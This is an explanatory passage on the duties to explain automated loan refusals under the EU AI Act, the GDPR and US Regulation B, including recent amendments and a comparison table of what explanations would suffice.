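### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when the decision is based on the system's output, even if a human made the final choice. The organisation that uses the system must give the explanation, so a loan applicant can ask the lender without having to find out who built its classifier.

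Few people can rely on these duties yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed Article 12 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products. Article 86 keeps its original date of 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The provisions that define these systems do not start to apply until December 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect before then.

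A system in service before the new date, such as a lender's classifier, must meet the requirements for high-risk systems only if someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

It is also unclear how far the Act covers written rules. One of its recitals excludes programs that only carry out rules people have defined, which could exempt the lender's two rules and Robodebt's averaging. But the 2026 amendments added a list of system types that includes expert systems. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply whether the program learned its method or a person wrote it.

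### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have to give reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The CFPB, the federal agency for consumer finance, says the reasons must be specific and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The reasons are meant to help people correct mistakes, improve their credit and detect discrimination.

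The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025, but that didn't repeal the statute or regulation that imposes this duty.

Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which removes the duty to give reasons. One change, the removal of the "effects test", affects what an applicant can do with those reasons. Under that test, a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, even if the lender had not intended to discriminate.

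### The refused loan under each law

The same refusal needs a different account for each duty:

| Duty | Probably enough | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | "We used your income, debt and guarantor status. Your debt was above our limit and you had no guarantor. Changing either would have led to approval." | The score of 0.83, or the classifier's complete code |
| AI Act, Article 12 | An automatic log of the application, the classifier's version, its output and the officer's action | A letter giving the reasons |
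| AI Act, Article 86 | "A program recommended refusal and our officer agreed. The main grounds were your debt and the lack of a guarantor." | The event log, or reasons that don't mention the program |
| Regulation B | "Debt too high; no guarantor", if the lender scored those facts | "Score too low", or the same reasons if the classifier used only the postcode |

The GDPR answer ends with a contrastive explanation, the part most likely to help the applicant decide what to do next. The rule system's record contains almost everything needed for the three explanations, and the lender only has to turn it into sentences. To produce a useful event log, the lender would need to add the times and the program version.

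With a classifier, the lender first has to find out which facts decided the case. If the model is too large for a solver, the lender may have only an approximate method such as LIME, so the lender's letter could give clear, specific reasons that are wrong.

A lender may not want to give the true reason for a refusal. If the classifier refused an applicant because of her postcode, Regulation B requires the lender to tell her so. She might then suspect that the postcode stands in for ethnicity and ask for the refusal rates of different groups. Until July 2026, a large unexplained difference could have supported a claim under Regulation B without proof that the lender meant to discriminate. Regulation B no longer allows such a claim, so she has one fewer way to challenge the refusal even when she knows the reason for it.
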